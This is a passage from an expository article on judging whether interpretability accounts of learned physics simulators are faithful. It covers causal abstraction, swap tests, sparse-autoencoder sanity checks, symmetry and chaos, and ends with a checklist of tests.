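The studies of springs, storms and board games used such different methods that their conclusions are hard to compare. The table compares the main cases on the four claims set out at the start: that a quantity can be read from the network, that changing it changes the output, that the network ordinarily uses it, and that researchers know the whole algorithm.

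| Network and quantity | Readable | Changes the output | Used | Algorithm known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers for undamped springs: matrix exponential | Yes, R² up to 0.84 | Yes, in 18 of 25 networks | Probably | No, other methods also fit |
| Orbit transformer with a short context: force | Yes, R² about 0.999 | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Disc simulator: which discs are close | Yes, from attention scores | Not tested | Not tested | No |
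| Graph network with short messages: force | Yes, R² 0.95 to 1.00 | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Largely |
| Pendulum network: energy | Yes, R² 1.00 | No systematic effect found | Unsettled | No |
| Walrus: vortices | Not measured | Yes | Not tested | No |
| GraphCast: tropical cyclones | Yes, F1 0.48 | Yes | Probably | No |
| RedMotion: speed of a road user | Yes, accuracy up to 0.945 | Yes | Not tested | No |
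| Othello-GPT: the board | Yes, accuracy 0.996 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Leela: the third move | Yes, accuracy 0.92 | Yes | Yes, in some positions | Partly |

Only the board games and the restricted graph networks get a clear yes for "used". In the graph networks, the designers left no other route for the information. In Othello, the rules determine which moves should be legal after each edit, so researchers could check the result exactly. The equations of motion could provide the same kind of check for springs, orbits and discs, so it's a little surprising that those rows are weaker. Most of the gaps are untried experiments rather than failed ones.

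### Right about the network, wrong about the physics

An account can be faithful to a network whose physics is wrong. The cart simulator from the earlier example should output x + 0.5v, but suppose that after training it computes x + 0.48v. A faithful account would then say that the network adds 0.48 times the velocity, even though this is wrong for carts. An account that says it adds half the velocity would get the physics right but misdescribe the network. The dark-matter formula mentioned earlier also misdescribes its network, since it predicted dense regions better than the network did.

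A faithful account has to match the network's outputs better than the textbook equations do, which means predicting where the network goes wrong and by how much. A close overall match isn't enough. If the network's errors make up a thousandth of the variance of its outputs, the equations will match those outputs with an R² of about 0.999, even though nobody has looked inside the network. A faithful account of Walrus, for example, should reproduce its errors in the energy spectrum.

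The opposite inference, from the network to the world, needs separate evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mechanism found in a model at first provides only hypotheses about the system the model was trained on, because the model may reach its predictions through a different process from the one that generated the data. For instance, the attention weights in the zebrafish network suggest how fish respond to fast neighbours, but confirming this response requires experiments on fish.

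### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of faithfulness. It treats an explanation as a small program with named variables, such as "velocity", and requires a map from the network's activations to their values. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out several versions of the definition, which goes back to 2019 work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

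In the strictest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable has its own non-overlapping block of neurons, and any leftover neurons go into an unused block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that without the blocks, the definition requires the program and the network to agree under matching changes but doesn't specify where in the network each variable is.

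The usual test runs the network on two inputs, a base b and a source s. If V is a variable, the requirement is

network(b, with V's block taken from s) = program(b, with V taken from s)

Networks rarely store a quantity in its own set of neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible map φ to the activation, swap one block of the resulting numbers, and then undo φ. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the program's. The score is the share of swaps on new data for which the network and the program agree. For a language model, agreeing means choosing the same word. A simulator outputs real numbers, which almost never match exactly, so it needs a different score, such as the distance in metres between the two predictions.

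An invertible map can also fix a problem from the cart example. When the activation was (x + v, x), patching along the probe's direction changed both position and velocity, and the two effects cancelled. The map φ(h) = (h₁ − h₂, h₂) turns this activation into (v, x). Changing v from 1 to 3 and then undoing the map changes the activation from (3, 2) to (5, 2), and the prediction becomes 3.5, the correct value. No rotation could do this, because the directions used to read velocity and position are not at right angles.

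### One oscillator, two accounts

Take the undamped spring with a natural frequency of 1 and a time step of 0.1. One account describes its state by position and velocity and multiplies them by four fixed coefficients. Another uses the amplitude r, which is the largest distance the weight reaches, and the phase p, where

x = r cos p, v = −r sin p

At each step it leaves r unchanged and adds 0.1 to p. The two accounts give the same prediction for every input over any number of steps, so comparing their forecasts cannot distinguish them.

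Swaps can do this. Suppose the base spring is at (1, 0), so r = 1 and p = 0, and the source is at (0, −2), so r = 2 and p = π/2, a quarter of a cycle.

| Value copied from the source | State after the swap | Predicted next state |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | (1, −2) | (0.795, −2.090) |
| Position | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Amplitude | (2, 0) | (1.990, −0.200) |
| Phase | (0, −1) | (−0.100, −0.995) |

If swapping a block moves the prediction to (0.795, −2.090), and the other source states give equally good matches, the network has a separate variable for velocity. If swapping a block instead gives (1.990, −0.200), that would be evidence of a variable for amplitude.

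But this works only if the researcher limits the map φ. Suppose the activation is (x, v). A nonlinear φ can convert x and v into r and p, swap r, and convert back. The activation becomes (2, 0), and the network predicts (1.990, −0.200). The network passes the amplitude test perfectly without storing an amplitude, because φ calculated it. With a linear φ the test fails, as it should, because no weighted sum of x and v equals the amplitude.

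### Maps that fit anything

Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this problem. If φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every program that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for swaps between real inputs. This is because each input usually produces a slightly different activation, so a complicated enough φ can work like a lookup table that matches each activation to its input and returns a new activation that leads to the program's answer.

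The proof assumes that one could list all possible inputs, which is true of sentences but not of continuous positions and velocities. This difference matters little for simulators in practice, because a computer stores every state to a finite number of digits.

Sutter and colleagues also found this effect in experiments. They used a task in which a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. With a flexible φ, *untrained* language models matched the chosen program on 100 per cent of swaps. A flexible φ also worked, though less accurately, on two small models that had finished training without learning the task.

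One could reasonably reply that a lookup table shouldn't work on new cases. When φ was fitted on one set of names and tested on another, the match was poor. However, φ did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary random split of the data isn't enough. For a spring, one could fit the map on small swings and test it on large ones.

The other obvious remedy is to restrict φ to linear maps. While one of the language models was being trained, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas the most flexible maps scored close to 100 per cent throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction in principle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although small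 recurrent networks do. Simulators are often small too, and some of the transformers trained on y = wx encoded w quadratically, so a linear restriction could miss real variables in simulators.

As a compromise, researchers could allow a few nonlinear maps from physics, such as the conversion to amplitude and phase, but fix them in advance. A fixed formula can't serve as a lookup table. It could still compute the oscillator's amplitude when the network doesn't store it, so researchers should report whether a linear map works equally well.

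### Links that a linear map can create

Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a swap can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network, one that only distinguishes the inputs by some property and another that controls the output. A map that combines the two makes the property look like a cause.

Suppose a cart simulator has the activation (m, v), where m is the cart's mass relative to the average and v is its velocity. The track has no friction, so mass doesn't affect the motion, and the later layers ignore m and compute only the distance travelled in half a second, 0.5v. Suppose we then patch along the direction halfway between the two neurons, û = (1, 1)/√2. The base is a light cart with activation (−1, 1), and the source is a heavy cart at the same speed, (1, 1). The patch produces (0, 2), and the predicted distance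 rises from 0.5 to 1 metre because the patch turned half of the difference in mass into extra velocity. This result could wrongly suggest that the network makes heavy carts travel further.

The paper finds this effect in pretrained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Checking that the patched activation is realistic won't reveal the mistake here, because (0, 2) is the activation of an ordinary cart. In the earlier example of steering a cart to 11 metres per second, by contrast, the edit activated a unit that never operates on ordinary data.

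Changing the input reveals whether mass affects the prediction. If the researcher gives the network a heavier cart at the same speed, the prediction stays at 0.5 metres, which contradicts the supposed effect of mass. Deleting m would also leave the output unchanged. The first check is easy with physical inputs because a researcher can usually change one quantity and hold the others fixed. It is harder when the quantities are tied together, like speed and kinetic energy.

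### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on "exclusive or", a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced the function perfectly. Each of these could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. The researchers also tested two candidate programs. Both fitted, and they found 159 ways to match them to parts of the network with perfect scores on swaps.

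When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Looking for the simplest interpretation, as measured by sparsity, did not single one out.

I'd expect far fewer explanations to survive for a simulator, though nobody seems to have counted them.

An exclusive-or network gives a yes-or-no answer, so a wrong explanation has about an even chance of predicting the result of any one swap. A wrong explanation of the spring network would have to produce (0.795, −2.090) by chance. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several functions at once, at least up to four, and a simulator likewise predicts many numbers with the same weights. Even so, the tests in the spring study couldn't distinguish the two-step recurrence from the matrix exponential, because the recurrence's only intermediate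 value also appears in the matrix exponential.

One response is to accept several explanations, provided that each lets researchers predict and control the network well enough for their purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. The comparison is limited because researchers can edit a network's intermediate values, which they cannot do with a planet.

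Another response is to set stricter requirements for an explanation, including a causal reason for leaving out each component. Two circuits can each reproduce a behaviour alone without either being necessary. Disabling each one separately in the otherwise intact network would show whether the network relies on one, needs both, or works with either.

### Sparse autoencoders with random dictionaries

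A sparse autoencoder can produce convincing features even if it has learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These baselines scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
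|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the baselines is only partly random. It lets each dictionary vector move until its cosine similarity with its starting position falls to 0.8, so training can determine up to 36 per cent of the vector's squared length. Even so, high scores on these measures clearly don't show that an autoencoder has found the variables the network uses.

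Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The top-k type, which the Walrus and GraphCast studies used, recovered 43 per cent. All four types mainly found the most common features. If the top-k type had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, it would have missed any that were active less than about once in 1,000 examples. It is encouraging that an autoencoder found cyclones, which cover only about one GraphCast node in 10,000, but it may have missed other rare patterns.

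Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar check outside language, on AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. Of the trained autoencoder's features, 88 per cent matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, whereas a typical one of the 64 numbers matched 12. An autoencoder with a frozen random dictionary was similarly selective, so the selectivity came from sparsity rather than from learning a good dictionary. Training improved reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the random dictionary did.

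In GraphCast, the best feature detected cyclones far better than any single neuron, but some of that gap may come from sparsity alone. Comparing the feature with those from a frozen random dictionary fitted to the same activations would show how much.

### Axioms for a complete account

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose rules for judging whether an account describes a whole network. Their example is a transformer that decides whether any choice of true and false for five variables can satisfy ten conditions. The analyst divides the network into stages and writes a program with the same number of steps. One function translates activations into the program's variables, and another translates them back. The program then has to satisfy four axioms:

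| Axiom | What the analyst runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program from the start to step i | The network's translated activation after stage i |
| Component equivalence | Step i alone, from the network's translated activation before stage i | The network's translated activation after stage i |
| Prefix replaceability | The network, with the program in place of its first i stages | The network's original output |
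| Component replaceability | The network, with the program in place of stage i alone | The network's original output |

Each match must hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, where ε is a small error rate. The analyst estimates ε by counting failures on test data. For example, if there are no failures in 300 random inputs, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

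The axioms about prefixes are necessary because errors can build up. If each of four steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 81 per cent of the time. The replaceability axioms can reveal information in the activation that the program leaves out. If later layers depend on that information, an activation rebuilt from the program's variables will lack it, and the output will change.

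Under Palumbo and colleagues' axioms, the network would have to give the same prediction as before. This is stricter than the corresponding test in the spring study, which counted any result better than guessing as a success. For a simulator, the requirement would need a tolerance in place of exact equality, as with causal abstraction.

The axioms don't replace swaps. They always compare the program and the network on the same unaltered input, so they can't show what happens when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Palumbo and colleagues themselves describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

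### States that no real system could reach

Swapping values between inputs can create physically impossible combinations. Researchers usually swap in only values that real inputs produce, but values that are each realistic can still be impossible together. For example, a spring of mass 1 stretched to x = 2 stores at least 2 units of energy. If an energy of 0.5 is copied in from another spring, no velocity is possible, so the account gives no prediction for what the network should do, and a strange output wouldn't count against it.

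A sensible choice of variables avoids many impossible combinations of values. A spring can have any velocity at any position, and any phase at any amplitude, but its position limits which energies it can have. The researcher can leave out any impossible combinations that remain, such as overlapping solid balls.

The combination doesn't have to be reachable, however, as long as the account makes a definite prediction for it. Othello-GPT gave the right moves for boards that no legal game could produce. The rules still determine which moves are legal on such a board, so the edit had a correct answer.

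Simulators that receive the full state also allow a check that is difficult with text. After the researcher swaps in the source's velocity, the activation should represent a spring in state (1, −2). The researcher can then run the network directly on that state and compare the two activations. A large difference would suggest that the edit missed another copy of the velocity or changed something else.

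### Symmetry

A symmetry can provide a test, though it can also make effects cancel, as it did in the transfer correlation for energy. Turning an orbit by 90 degrees changes a force of (2, 0) to (0, 2) but not the energy, so a direction that supposedly represents energy should give the same reading before and after the turn. For the oscillator, letting 0.1 time units pass should increase the phase by 0.1 and leave the amplitude unchanged.

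If a network doesn't respect the symmetry exactly, a faithful account has to include how it departs from it. An account of GraphCast based only on atmospheric physics, for example, would leave out the features tied to its mesh.

Symmetry also means that some differences between accounts don't matter. A system that looks the same from every angle has no natural axes, so one training run may store the two velocity components along the horizontal and vertical axes and another along two diagonals. Comparing single directions would make the networks look different, even though both represent the same two-dimensional velocity. The comparison should therefore cover the whole plane the two directions span.

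### Chaos and the length of a test

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If a difference of 0.001 grows as eᵗ, it reaches 1 after

t = ln(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9 time units

With steps of 0.1, that is 69 steps. Making the account a thousand times more accurate would only double the time, from 6.9 to 13.8. No account of a large network will match it perfectly, so the two rollouts will eventually diverge completely, even if the account describes every step very well.

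Small errors matter less in other systems. A single planet orbiting a star is not chaotic, although Liao and Cao describe their Kepler system that way. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with a period of 2π, an error of 0.001 in the radius changes the period by about 0.15 per cent. The planet drifts steadily from its predicted position and is 1 unit off only after roughly 670 time units. Errors matter even less in a damped spring, which ends up at rest whatever the details, so an account with the wrong frequency would eventually agree perfectly with the network.

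A long rollout is therefore too strict a test for chaotic systems and too lenient a one for damped systems. Liao and Cao use a single step, which avoids both problems. A few more steps can reveal smaller effects, provided the test stops well before chaos dominates the result. Over longer periods, it makes more sense to compare statistics, such as the energy at each scale or the average number of storms.

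Chaos also makes edits harder to interpret. Even a meaningless change to a weather forecast will alter the details everywhere if the forecast runs for long enough. Unedited forecasts from very slightly different starting states show how much variation to expect, and an edit has to produce a larger or more consistent change than that.

### A list of tests

The following tests would support a claim that an account of a learned simulator is faithful:

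1. **Write the account down as a program before testing it.** Name its variables, where the network holds each one, and the range of states the account covers. Include at least one rival program that makes the same forecasts.
2. **Check that each variable is readable on new states.** Run the same probe on the raw inputs, an untrained copy of the network and shuffled values. For sparse features, add an autoencoder with a frozen random dictionary.
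3. **Swap one variable at a time between states.** Compare the whole predicted state with the program's answer, in physical units, and report the rival program's error as well. Check that quantities the program expects to stay fixed do so.
4. **Keep the map simple and test it somewhere new.** Start with a linear map. Fit it on one range of states, such as small swings, and test it on another. A map that works equally well on an untrained network is evidence against the account.
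5. **Make the same change in the input.** A heavier cart should have the same effect as a larger mass inside the network. If it doesn't, the swap may have linked two unrelated directions.
6. **Compare the edited activation with a real one.** Run the network on the state that the edit is supposed to represent. Leave out combinations for which the program has no definite answer.
7. **Replace stages of the network with steps of the program.** Do this for single stages and for everything up to a given stage, and measure how far the output moves. Then disable the components that the account calls irrelevant.
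8. **Apply the symmetries of the system.** Rotate, reflect or shift the input and check that each variable changes as it should. Measure signed effects separately for mirror-image states so that they can't cancel.
9. **Predict the network's mistakes.** Test the program on states unlike the training data, where the network and the equations disagree. The program should side with the network.
10. **Choose the length of the rollout from the system.** Measure how fast small differences grow, and stop while the account's own error is still small. Use statistics for anything longer.
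11. **Repeat the work on networks trained from other random starts.** An account can be faithful to one network and wrong about the next, so a claim about a whole type of simulator needs several.
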